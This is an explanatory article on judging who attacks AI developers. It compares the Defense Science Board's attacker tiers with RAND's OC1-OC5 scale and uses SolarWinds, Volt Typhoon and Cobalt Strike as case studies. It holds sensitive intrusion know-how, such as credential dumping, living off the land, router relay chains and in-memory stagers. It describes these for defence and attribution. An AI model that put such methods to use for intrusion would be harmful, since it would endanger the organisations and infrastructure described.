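# How state hackers pass for ordinary criminals, and what that means for judging attackers on AI developers

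## What are criminal and state tiers, and how is an attacker placed in one?

Hackers who break into company and government networks fall into two broad groups. Criminal actors work for money and without government direction. They steal data to sell, or scramble a victim's files and demand a ransom. State actors work for a government, as its staff or under its direction, and usually want secrets or a foothold from which to disrupt another country's services. Victims rarely know at first which kind attacked them. Attribution, the work of finding out who carried out an attack and saying how sure one is, can take months.

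Defenders have to decide early how worried to be, so they put the attacker in a tier, a rank for how capable they think the attacker is. They base it on how advanced the tools and methods they can see appear to be. People tend to call the lower tiers criminal and the upper ones state. Companies that develop AI models now think about their own intruders in this way, because many people would like to steal their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone could copy to have the trained model. But state actors often use the same cheap software as criminal actors, or work with programs already on the victim's machines, and a few have planted clues that point to someone else. A defender who chooses the tier from the visible tools may therefore prepare for the wrong attacker.

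### What happens in an intrusion

In most intrusions, attackers get in, gain more access rights, move between machines, maintain their access and take data, though they repeat and reorder these steps. The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, included all of them. It is named after a company whose software other businesses use to manage their networks. Sella Nevo, an information scientist at the US research organisation RAND, described the operation in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

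An attacker may get in by sending an employee a booby-trapped message, logging in with a stolen password, or exploiting a flaw in a machine that can be reached from the internet. The message stays in a mailbox, an access log records the login's time and address, and the exploit may leave a strange request in a server's records. The SolarWinds attackers went after resellers, local firms that sell Microsoft's products and often keep access to their customers' systems. Nevo's best estimate is that they also entered SolarWinds through a reseller. Once inside, they tampered with the system that assembles the company's software. Its developers still saw their own clean code, but customers received an update containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. About 18,000 organisations installed the update.

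An intruder's first account usually gives access to little, so the intruder then tries to gain an administrator's rights, often by collecting other people's passwords. On the networks of the resellers' customers, the attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's login protocol that gave them every username and password. Operating systems log changes of privilege, and security software may catch a program reading the memory where passwords are stored. The intruder then moves from machine to machine towards whatever is worth taking. Each move involves a login, and investigators look for unusual ones, such as an accountant's laptop connecting to a database server or an administrator logging in at four in the morning.

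To stay in a system, an intruder needs a way back in. This usually leaves traces on the machine (a new file, a changed setting, an extra account) and on the network, because the intruder needs to send orders. The orders come from a command-and-control server, a computer the attacker uses to direct machines they have broken into. The SolarWinds backdoor waited about two weeks before contacting one. Its traffic imitated SolarWinds software's normal traffic, and the attackers added their own files to the lists of programs that antivirus software ignores. By later estimates, they had about 14 months of undetected access.

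In the last stage, the attackers took data. They picked out more than 200 of the 18,000 organisations, including Microsoft and the US Treasury, and sent orders to copy emails, documents and certificates. Outgoing traffic leaves a record of how much data went where, but often not of what the data was, and Nevo noted that nobody outside fully knows what the attackers took. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, eventually noticed activity that did not look quite right. Once investigators had a pattern to search for, they found it in one network after another.

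Few victims have all of these records, because logs expire and careful intruders delete them. Analysts therefore judge an attacker from incomplete evidence, much of it about software.

### Malware, commodity tools and zero-days

Malware is software written to do harm. *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of hacking methods, separates malware from tools, which have a legitimate purpose but which attackers abuse. Its example of a tool is PsExec, which administrators use to run commands on remote machines. Here, a commodity tool means attack software that many unrelated groups can buy, download or copy, whatever its author meant it for. Custom malware is code written by or for one group.

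MITRE advises defenders to watch for traces in software, including the time it was compiled, its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), and watermarks, such as those in the output of Cobalt Strike, a commercial kit for testing a network's defences that both criminals and states misuse. MITRE also warns that attackers mostly acquire their tools where the victim can't see it happen.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* also covers flaws in hardware and in the built-in software of devices. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that researchers find zero-days every day across hundreds of products. An attacker has to find one before the maker has repaired it. Large organisations can put dozens of people on the search. Governments also have other ways to get zero-days. China requires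 researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the state, which, Nevo said, passes them to its hacking units.

### Who, how able, and how much effort

An analyst explaining an intrusion has to work out who did it, how capable that group is in general, and how much effort it put into this operation. People often treat these as one question.

The SolarWinds attack can be described by its sponsor, the attackers' general ability and the effort they put into this operation. Investigators attribute it to Cozy Bear, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Analysts have judged the group's general ability from many operations over years. Its usual tools include ordinary software, and MITRE, which lists the group as APT29, records its use of Cobalt Strike and of Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords. The effort in this operation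 was very high. The attackers tested their code on SolarWinds' servers for months, and a person steered each of the 200-odd later intrusions, which Nevo took as a sign of how much they were willing to invest.

Judging an attacker's effort, general ability and identity takes different kinds of evidence. A single case file is direct evidence only of the effort that left traces. This visible effort is the attack's apparent sophistication, or how advanced it looks from the tools and methods investigators can see. Assessing general ability requires a history of cases, and identifying the attacker usually requires evidence from outside the victim's network.

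Some writers treat an attacker's identity and its capability as separate questions. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) separates who the adversary is from how it operates, then sorts adversaries into six tiers by expected capability and resources. But the fourth tier consists of insiders (a satellite operator's staff, contractors and suppliers), who are grouped by their position and may differ greatly in skill. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019), which describes a market where almost anyone can buy advanced attack software, has three classes of sophistication. The middle class, "emerging actors", includes both nation-states and criminal organisations, so placing an attacker there doesn't show which of the two it is.

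### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published one of the more careful rankings of attackers in 2013. Its report, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, sorts them by what they can do with vulnerabilities, the flaws that let them in. Attackers in the bottom two tiers mainly exploit known flaws, those in the middle two can discover new ones, and those in the top two can create flaws in products that were sound.

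Tier I attackers rely on code that other people wrote. Tier II attackers can build their own tools to exploit publicly known flaws. Tier III attackers find and use unknown malicious code, hide it deep in the operating system, and target executives and other key users for data to sell to other criminals. Tier IV attackers are "criminal or state actors" who work in organised, well-funded teams to discover new flaws and write code to exploit them. The Board placed only states in Tier V and above. Tier V states tamper with commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI states combine hacking with spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and have the money and people to run many such operations at once.

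Tier IV therefore includes both criminal and state attackers, so an analyst who correctly places an attacker there cannot tell from the tier alone which kind it is.

The Board wrote that higher-tier attackers use the lowest-level method that will do the job and "hide" among the mass of lower-tier activity to avoid exposing their best techniques. It added that states may also employ outside groups as proxies, which gives a middle-tier group access to higher-tier capabilities. It also wrote that scale separates Tier VI from Tier V, since almost any target might fall to Tier VI methods given enough time and money. Low-tier attackers can also pick up very sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed. Attack toolkits at the time cost between $40 and $4,000.

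A tier is a ceiling on what an attacker could do, and a given attack may fall well below it. But the Board illustrated its tiers with methods. Its example of a Tier I threat is phishing, a malicious email from a stranger, and its example of Tier II is spear-phishing, where the email seems to come from someone the victim knows. It put the complex Flame virus in Tier IV because writing it most likely took a well-funded professional team. Its example for the top tiers is Project GUNMAN, a case in which the Soviets hid transmitters in sixteen IBM typewriters at US diplomatic buildings between 1976 and 1984. American engineers found the transmitters only after a tip from a friendly intelligence service. A reader who remembers these examples but forgets that a tier is a ceiling will assume that a phishing email comes from a Tier I attacker.

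The ranking mattered because different tiers called for different responses. The Board judged that sound defences can stop Tiers I and II, but that fixing known flaws is not enough against Tiers III and IV. Against the top two tiers, it judged that the country must also rely on deterrence, which requires knowing whom to deter. The Board had also seen that a simple toolkit is a poor guide to whether an attacker will succeed. The Defense Department's own test attackers, small teams using software anyone could download, typically disrupted military exercises so badly that the exercises practically had to start again.

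### RAND's five categories of operation

The ranking that AI developers and their advisers cite most is newer. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that Nevo led, set out five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, after consulting security specialists from government, industry and AI companies. RAND pairs each category with a security level, a grade of protection meant to withstand it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up on protecting research know-how, reproduce the definitions:

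| Category and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups in untargeted or low-priority attacks |
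| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
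| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The figures are rough upper limits. An operation belongs to a category if it is about as capable as the one described, or less so, and each category includes the capacities of those below it. RAND calls the categories thresholds along a continuum, so a group of thirty people who spend eight months on a target falls between OC3 and OC4. The oddest grouping is in OC3, which includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that both can get past the first line of defence, the syndicate perhaps with a zero-day and the insider by already being inside, and that defending against either costs about the same.

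RAND's categories classify operations. Their titles name kinds of people, but RAND calls the titles intuitive examples and says the definition overrides them. The same attacker can therefore fall into different categories. In RAND's examples, an experienced hacker who tries the same trick on thousands of websites is running an OC1 operation, and a capable group on a low-priority job is running an OC2 one. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of operations worldwide reach OC5. Nevo compares OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. Because the category depends on the operation, a state that gives one officer a few weeks and a small budget could be running something close to OC2, although none of RAND's OC2 examples mentions a state.

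An attacker's budget is also hard to estimate from outside. RAND's figures cover spending on the specific operation, with infrastructure counted separately. A state that has already paid for an attack method can reuse it at little extra cost, so a cheap operation may depend on large earlier spending.

### How a tool turns into a label

People who summarise RAND's scale tend to treat its categories of operations as types of attacker, understandably, since the titles are easier to remember than the definitions. In Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short web summary from the security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report, the categories run from "opportunistic, financially driven criminals" up to nation-state operations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) presents them as tiers for distinguishing "adversary groups"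 and mostly gives only their titles. The same paper reports finding no standard way to analyse adversaries across biological, chemical and cyber misuse of AI, which may be why RAND's scale is stretched to fill the gap. Even Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer in a footnote to the "set of actors" within OC3.

Suppose a company finds that an intruder came in through a phishing email and ran Mimikatz. Both take little effort, so the analyst infers a small operation, and from that a group of modest ability. Reasoning that most such groups are criminal, the analyst then reports the intruder as criminal. The analyst has assessed only the effort behind the attack, but has used it to judge the group's ability and whether the group is criminal or state. The use of Mimikatz could not have settled the question, because MITRE lists the tool for the criminal groups FIN6 and TA505 and also for APT28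 and APT29, which Western governments tie to Russian intelligence.

Criminals can also be mistaken for states. Custom malware suggests paid developers, paid developers suggest a large budget, and a large budget suggests a government. The first two inferences are often reasonable, and the Defense Science Board reasoned that way about Flame. The last overlooks the well-funded criminals in Tier IV. A current example in MITRE's catalogue is The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that supplies its partners with a custom program for disabling a victim's security software.

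RAND's own estimates suggest that an attacker's method is seldom enough to place them in a top category. Its experts scored 38 ways of stealing model weights for each category, and rated only eight as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. If the scores are right, seeing one of those eight would be good evidence of a very capable attacker, though the experts disagreed most about what the upper categories can do. The other 30 do not distinguish attackers in OC1 to OC3 from those in OC4 and OC5. It is harder to judge how far a simple attack should lower one's estimate of the attacker, and doing so requires looking at the cases.

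Analysts also have an incomplete record of past attacks to compare new ones with. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and know them well, but that there is "huge uncertainty" at the top. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of were never made public. Analysts' picture of a state operation therefore comes from the ones that somebody caught and chose to publish. If a state intrusion used cheap tools and was recorded as crime, it is missing from that picture and makes cheap tools look slightly more typical of criminals.

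## How did Volt Typhoon stay hidden with its victims' own tools?

The hacking group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese government. It spent years inside American power, water, transport and communications networks before investigators detected it. It mostly ran programs its victims already had, which security specialists call living off the land. An analyst who looked only at the tools would have seen little that a criminal or the victim's own IT staff could not have used.

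### The public record, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft publicly identified the group on 24 May 2023 in *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques*. It described a state-sponsored group in China, active since mid-2021, with victims in Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. On the same day, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint advisory on the group's methods (Lostri, 2023).

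In December 2023 Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen, reported that Volt Typhoon was hiding its traffic behind the KV-botnet, a set of hijacked machines under one operator's control that included home and small-office routers too old to receive security updates. On 31 January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had deleted the botnet's malware from hundreds of routers with a court's authorisation. Even *Volt Typhoon* (2024), a report by China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) that disputes the whole case, recounts these events.

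In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the fullest official account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from the other four countries. PRC stands for the People's Republic of China. The agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. In some networks the American agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years. That would mean it got in by early 2019, more than two years before the starting date Microsoft had given.

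The American agencies were also surer than Microsoft about the group's purpose. They judged with high confidence that it was positioning itself to reach control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps, valves and electrical switches, and feared that it would disrupt them in a crisis or war. They inferred this from the choice of targets, which did not fit ordinary espionage, and from what the intruders did once inside. After stealing passwords they were mostly inactive, but they did collect diagrams of control equipment. Nobody had seen them use their access to break anything, and Fortune (2024) remarked that month that the group "still hasn't played its hand". The agencies were therefore judging intentions, though years of preparation are hard to explain otherwise.

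Volt Typhoon is still active. In December 2025, Zachary Tudor of the Idaho National Laboratory told a congressional hearing that hackers linked to the Chinese government were "pre-positioned" to attack the electric grid, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), published by Lumen's researchers in October 2026, describes three years of newer activity, during which they notified hundreds of victims. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

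### Why the scanners had little to match

A malware scanner works largely by checking whether a file's hash or stretches of its code match traces, called indicators of compromise, that analysts have seen in earlier attacks. If an intruder brings no files of their own, the scanner has almost nothing to compare.

According to CISA, Volt Typhoon typically began by studying the target's network, security measures, key IT staff and normal user behavior. It got in by exploiting a flaw in a device at the network's edge, such as a firewall or router. It then looked for an administrator's password, which was sometimes stored insecurely on that same device, and logged in through the virtual private network, the encrypted connection that staff use to work remotely. From there it used Windows' ordinary remote-desktop feature to reach the domain controller, the server that holds the account of every user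 on the network. It copied the account database with maintenance programs that come with Windows, and probably cracked the passwords on its own machines, where the victim could not see it.

After that the intruders could log in as almost anyone. A valid login doesn't set off a scanner, and copying a database looks much like making a backup. In some cases the intruders may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours, so that their logins wouldn't look unusual.

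CISA lists twenty programs and commands built into Windows that the group used to explore networks. They include ping, which checks whether another machine answers, and PowerShell, which administrators use to automate their work. CISA (2024) explains in a companion guide why defenders find such activity hard to spot. The programs carry genuine digital signatures, so staff often assume they are safe for everyone to run. Makers of security software may assume the same, or administrators may ask them to ignore the programs so that administrators' work isn't blocked. Attackers can also shorten a command, and a rule that looks for the full wording will miss it.

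Poor records make intruders even harder to spot. The default settings on most systems don't log enough detail to tell an intruder's commands from an administrator's, and some suppliers charge extra for fuller logs. Where logs do exist, vulnerability scanners and automated maintenance accounts fill them with harmless actions that look suspicious. According to the guide, security staff who work separately from the IT department also don't know what it normally does, and in large organisations an investigation can take months while the intruder spreads further.

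The agencies know how well this works partly from their own tests. CISA's red teams, which attack networks with permission to test them, often live off the land, and defenders rarely notice. These teams have shown that an attacker can take over a whole network while spending little or nothing on tools, so the method is just as available to a criminal with a small budget.

Volt Typhoon did bring in some software, nearly all of it commodity tools. CISA found that the group had run the password extractor Mimikatz. On two servers in one network, the intruders installed Fast Reverse Proxy, a program that opens a covert channel to the outside, under file names that looked routine. They also used a free memory-capture program made for forensic investigators. So it is fair to say that the group rarely used malware inside victims' networks, but not that it never did.

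### What defenders look for instead

When the programs are legitimate, defenders have to look at who is running them, where and when. The agencies mainly advise recording a baseline of what users, administrators and programs normally do, and investigating departures from it. For example, PowerShell is worth investigating on a receptionist's computer, though it is routine on an IT administrator's. This requires detailed logs, gathered in a central store where an intruder can't alter them. The agencies suggest software that continually checks the logs against the baseline, with alerts tuned so that analysts aren't overwhelmed. To reduce opportunities for misuse, they also advise letting only the people who need a program run it, and separating office networks from control systems.

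CISA points to a few signs of Volt Typhoon. Windows logs operations on its databases, and those entries last longer than the ones in the security log, so a record of someone copying the account database into a temporary folder may survive long after the theft. An entry showing that the security log was cleared is worth investigating, since administrators don't generally do that. Two logins by one user from distant places within a short time suggest a stolen password. A genuine file in the wrong folder can also be a sign. In one network, the intruders had put an outdated copy of a Microsoft component where it didn't belong.

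Volt Typhoon's hackers were careful, but they still left traces. In one case, a firewall's crash log held evidence of the attack that had probably let them in. In another, the command history on a domain controller showed that they had saved a list of successful logins to a file, and the disk's index still listed a second file they had created and then deleted.

The agencies concede that there is no foolproof way to detect living off the land. Baselines are especially weak against an intruder who stays for years, because defenders may draw one up while the intruder is already inside and count the intruder's logins as normal. They also help less against someone who has studied the staff's habits. When a baseline does work, it shows that somebody is misusing an account, but not who. CISA advises any victim who finds signs of the group to assume that it has every password on the network and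 to reset them all.

### Ten months in Littleton

Littleton, Massachusetts, is a town of around 10,000 people about 30 miles northwest of Boston. Its public utility supplies the town with electricity and water and also serves neighbouring Boxborough. CBS News noted that the town is not a major supplier to the federal government or a military base.

According to the American Public Power Association, the utility's general manager, Nick Lawler, took a call on a Friday afternoon in November 2023 that sounded like a scam. The caller said he was from the FBI, told Lawler that the utility was one of about 200 organisations Volt Typhoon had broken into, and asked him to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler wrote down the agent's name and rang the local FBI office himself, but he still had doubts until federal agents arrived on the Monday. The Record reports that the assistant general manager,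 David Ketchen, took the call. In both accounts, the utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI.

The intruders had been there since February 2023, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025), an alert from a body that shares security warnings among water utilities. That is about ten months, which matches the figure in the headline of SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Lawler told Boston 25 News, in *Targeting American Utilities*, that the intruders got in through a zero-day in the firewall, a term he said he had never heard before. A manager's memory of an unfamiliar technical term is weaker evidence than a named flaw would be. In one case that CISA confirmed, the intruders probably got in through a known firewall flaw that the owner had not patched.

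The utility was already installing monitoring equipment from Dragos, a control-system security company, and it now dropped the planned timetable. Dragos's analysts saw the intruders moving between machines close to the control systems using file sharing and remote desktop, both standard Windows features. Responders used those findings to remove the intruders, who had been collecting data on the control systems. Dragos reported that the compromised information included no sensitive customer data. The utility then rearranged its network, which had mixed office and control traffic.

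This comes from a case study Dragos published to promote its services, so its praise for the product needs discounting. Its details about what the intruders wanted are more useful. Customer records are the data a criminal could most easily sell or use for extortion, and nobody reported losing any.

CISA describes an unnamed water utility where the intruders spent nine months moving from server to server with an administrator's password. They reached a machine next to the control systems and looked through its saved connections, which potentially gave them a way into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

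### Relays, zero-days, targets and patience

The parts of the campaign that took the most resources were mostly outside the victims' networks, and the most elaborate was the relay system. An operator connects to a hijacked router, which passes the traffic through one or more other machines until it reaches the victim. The victim's logs record only the address of the last machine. If that machine is a router in an American home, the login looks like an employee working from home, and a check for logins from distant places would not flag it.

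Criminals run botnets too, so hijacked routers alone don't point to a state. But Black Lotus Labs found a replacement for the KV-botnet that criminals would find harder to match. The team calls the KV-botnet's takedown a major blow, but it had seen steady activity on the replacement, which it named Silent Train, since November 2023, shortly before the first disruption. Volt Typhoon breaks into routers, internet-connected gadgets and company machines when it needs them, links them into a chain, uses the chain against a chosen target, and cleans up afterwards, rather than keeping a standing network.

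According to Michael Horka, the lead researcher, Volt Typhoon could build a new chain from different machines in under two minutes, and an average session lasted about four hours (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). The group used more than 27 classes of device and reserved certain types for certain positions in the chain. Horka stressed that all this work went into hiding the operations, before any effort to break into the final targets.

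The design also makes the network hard to shut down. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI seized the internet domains of QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state hackers had used against American infrastructure. Silent Train has no comparable centre. Horka told Kapko that "there isn't one network to take down", and that the machines in use tomorrow will be completely different from today's. For the same reason, his team does not consider its list of known victims complete.

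Black Lotus Labs' warnings to victims led to investigations that found one likely zero-day and four confirmed ones, in Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. Companies use these products to manage many machines or networks from one place, often including their customers', so a single flaw can expose many of them. Two years earlier CISA had written that the group often used publicly available attack code for known flaws but was also adept at finding and exploiting new ones. The group seems to have used its zero-days to get in and then relied on tools already on the victims' systems, much as the Defense Science Board expected of high-tier attackers.

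The group also chose its targets deliberately. "It's not a spray and pray," Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, told reporters about its interest in telecoms and electric power, according to Fortune. Black Lotus Labs found that Hawaii, California and Texas were the most heavily targeted places, and connects this with American military and civilian operations in the Indo-Pacific. Littleton doesn't fit that pattern well. CISA has observed that some small victims provide critical services to larger organisations or key locations. That may explain other cases, but it doesn't obviously explain Littleton as CBS describes it.

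The group was also patient. In one network it probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years, and in another it did so twice within nine months. Staff change their passwords, so an intruder who wants lasting access has to keep collecting new ones. The agencies and private companies both saw little activity from the group after these thefts. A ransomware gang earns nothing until it uses its access, so it would be unusual for a criminal group to maintain access for years without using it.

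### China's claim that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang

Chinese officials nevertheless said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal group. On 15 April 2024, CVERC reported that the hackers were more likely criminals than a state group. The same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called them a ransomware gang named Dark Power with no state backing, according to Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party.

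CVERC searched for the 29 file samples that Microsoft and the five governments had published as traces of Volt Typhoon, and found 13 of them on VirusTotal, Google's public service for checking files against many virus scanners. VirusTotal linked those 13 to five internet addresses. CVERC then found the same five addresses in a report on Dark Power that the security company ThreatMon had published in April 2023. The report's list of addresses was missing from the page given in the table of contents, and CVERC found it only by moving a picture on the back cover. CVERC also pointed out that Dark Power used tools already on its victims' systems and deleted logs, and that a cyberattack had hit Guam's largest telecoms company in March 2023.

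CVERC claimed that the Chinese state group had been invented for money. The heads of the American security agencies had testified to Congress on 31 January 2024, days before the president's budget was due. Lumen had won a $110 million defence contract about a month before it published its report on the botnet.

The five addresses are the only technical link in this argument, and the link is weak. Unrelated programs can contact the same address if, for example, it belongs to a large hosting company or to a service that every Windows machine uses. In CVERC's table, two of the five addresses appear for all 13 samples. That could mean a single operator, but the same pattern would appear if the machines on which VirusTotal ran the samples contacted those addresses by themselves. The other 16 samples contributed nothing to this link. Dark Power also behaved differently from Volt Typhoon. By CVERC's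 account, the gang attacked at least ten organisations on several continents in March 2023, encrypted their files and left ransom notes.

CVERC had a stronger case when it complained that Microsoft and the five governments had named China without explaining how they knew. It was also right that some criminal groups are more capable than the average state. Neither point shows that Volt Typhoon is a criminal group, but anyone outside the agencies had to take the claim that China was responsible partly on trust.

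In July 2024 a second Chinese report alleged that American intelligence had "manipulated" ThreatMon into modifying its work on Dark Power, as quoted in Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024). ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, denied this in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. He said the company removed the indicators because further analysis suggested they might be wrong, and that its research did not support a connection with Volt Typhoon. Trellix, another security company CVERC cited, also rejected the link.

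According to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*, CVERC also misread a third company, Mandiant. Mandiant had written that it had not itself seen Volt Typhoon successfully break into a particular product, and CVERC treated this as contradicting CISA's warning that the group exploited it. Western security companies have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Western governments, so they have an interest in denying CVERC's claims. But CVERC's case depended on data from ThreatMon and Trellix, and neither company accepts CVERC's interpretation of it.

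In a third report in October 2024, CVERC (2024) accused the United States of carrying out false flag operations, attacks that use planted or imitated evidence to blame someone else. It also called Volt Typhoon a "political farce" that the American government had staged. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still described Volt Typhoon as an international ransomware group. *China's Influence Ops*, an analysis by the American security company SentinelOne, treated the CVERC report as propaganda meant partly to weaken support for US surveillance powers.

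Chinese diplomats may have privately acknowledged a role in the hacking. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a December 2024 meeting in Geneva between Chinese officials and the outgoing Biden administration. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the Chinese delegation linked years of break-ins at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing US support for Taiwan. This startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame criminals or accuse the United States.

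In *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the Journal calling the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", although most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. The Journal relied on unnamed sources and reported the American side's interpretation of what the Chinese meant. If the account is accurate, it weakens the ransomware story more than any dispute over internet addresses could, because a government has no reason to connect a criminal gang's break-ins with its own quarrel over Taiwan.

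## Why do states use Cobalt Strike and other shared tools?

Volt Typhoon used almost no software of its own inside its victims' networks. Other state actors do bring attack software, often the same software that ransomware gangs use. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial kit for testing a network's defences. The two common explanations are disguise, because a state's intrusions can get lost among the far more numerous criminal ones, and convenience, because a ready-made tool works well and saves the state's programmers from writing one. Much of the evidence fits both explanations, but the evidence that distinguishes them mostly favours convenience.

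### How a product for testers reached everyone else

Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012 to help security testers imitate attackers. The program handles most of what testers do once they are inside a client's network. According to *Full-Spectrum Cobalt Strike Detection* (2021), by Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, it has two main parts. Beacon is a backdoor that runs on the victim's machine and can carry out commands, record keystrokes, copy files and launch other programs such as Mimikatz. Each Beacon reports to the Team Server, a command-and-control server that several people can use at once to send orders and look through stolen data.

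Ransomware gangs and espionage groups need much the same things once they are inside a network, including passwords and a reliable way to send commands to the machines they control. They differ mainly at the end, when the gangs encrypt the files and the spies quietly copy them. Recorded Future saw gang members share scripts that reduced common Cobalt Strike tasks to a menu. It also cited a finding by the security company Cisco Talos that 66% of ransomware attacks in the last quarter of 2020 involved Cobalt Strike.

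Cobalt Strike's makers vetted buyers, and American export controls restricted sales, but criminals got copies anyway. Some stole older versions, removed the licence checks and passed on the "cracked" copies. Others used the trial version. Around November 2020 someone reportedly posted the source code of version 4.0 on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 2021 members of the better-connected Russian-language forums were giving cracked copies away, while sellers on lower-level forums charged for them. Recorded Future suspected that those sellers relied on beginners not knowing they could get the program for free.

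State actors used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike too. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) reported that groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran had used them, and linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017), an entry in its catalogue of hacking methods, classifies the program as malware, although security teams still buy it legally. A defender who finds Cobalt Strike's Beacon may therefore have found the work of a criminal, a state or a colleague running an authorised test.

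### What state groups changed and what they left alone

The SolarWinds attackers used Cobalt Strike, according to MITRE, as well as the custom backdoor in the tampered update. FireEye reported in December 2020 that they had written a new loader, a small program that unpacks another one into memory. FireEye believed that the loader ran a customised version of Beacon, Cobalt Strike's payload. So a group that could spend months tampering with a supplier's software still adapted a commercial product for part of its work instead of writing a replacement.

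The security company Secureworks has described in more detail how a group it calls TIN WOODLAWN adapted Cobalt Strike. Secureworks believes the Vietnamese government runs the group or assigns its tasks. The group steals trade secrets and has also targeted journalists and political opponents. It often delivers Cobalt Strike through an email with a malicious document.

TIN WOODLAWN rewrote the stager, the small first program that fetches the rest. The new stager worked in memory, so scanners that check files on disk had little to find. It then hid the next program inside a legitimate Windows process picked at random from a list. In one campaign, the hidden program was an encrypted copy of Mimikatz. The group had changed how its tools arrived and where they ran, but any criminal could get the tools themselves.

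The custom stager got past detections written for the ordinary version, but it also helped to identify the group. Its commands contained an odd abbreviation in a random mix of upper and lower case, and Secureworks knew of no other group that wrote them that way. By combining rules for generic Cobalt Strike behaviour with rules for this group's habits, its analysts concluded that the attacker was a government-sponsored group, not an opportunistic criminal. Secureworks noted that Cobalt Strike "can offer a threat actor anonymity" because so many people use it, and TIN WOODLAWN gave up some of that anonymity to avoid being detected.

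The Chinese group APT41 has used Cobalt Strike's trial version at least once, according to Recorded Future's 2021 profile. That version lacks important features for avoiding detection and leaves extra traces. The web requests from one old trial edition included a harmless piece of text that antivirus companies use to test their scanners. MITRE reports that in another campaign, APT41 used a separate program called DUSTPAN to load Cobalt Strike's Beacon program into memory.

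Other China-linked groups have left a conspicuous setting unchanged. Beacon's users can choose a profile, a set of instructions that makes its network traffic look harmless. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) estimated that about half of the Cobalt Strike servers with such a profile used one that imitates jQuery, a code library that millions of websites use. Criminals use this profile, and so do the China-linked groups RedGolf, RedHotel, RedNovember and UAT-6382. These groups may have customised other parts of the program, but a defender could not tell them from a ransomware gang by the profile alone.

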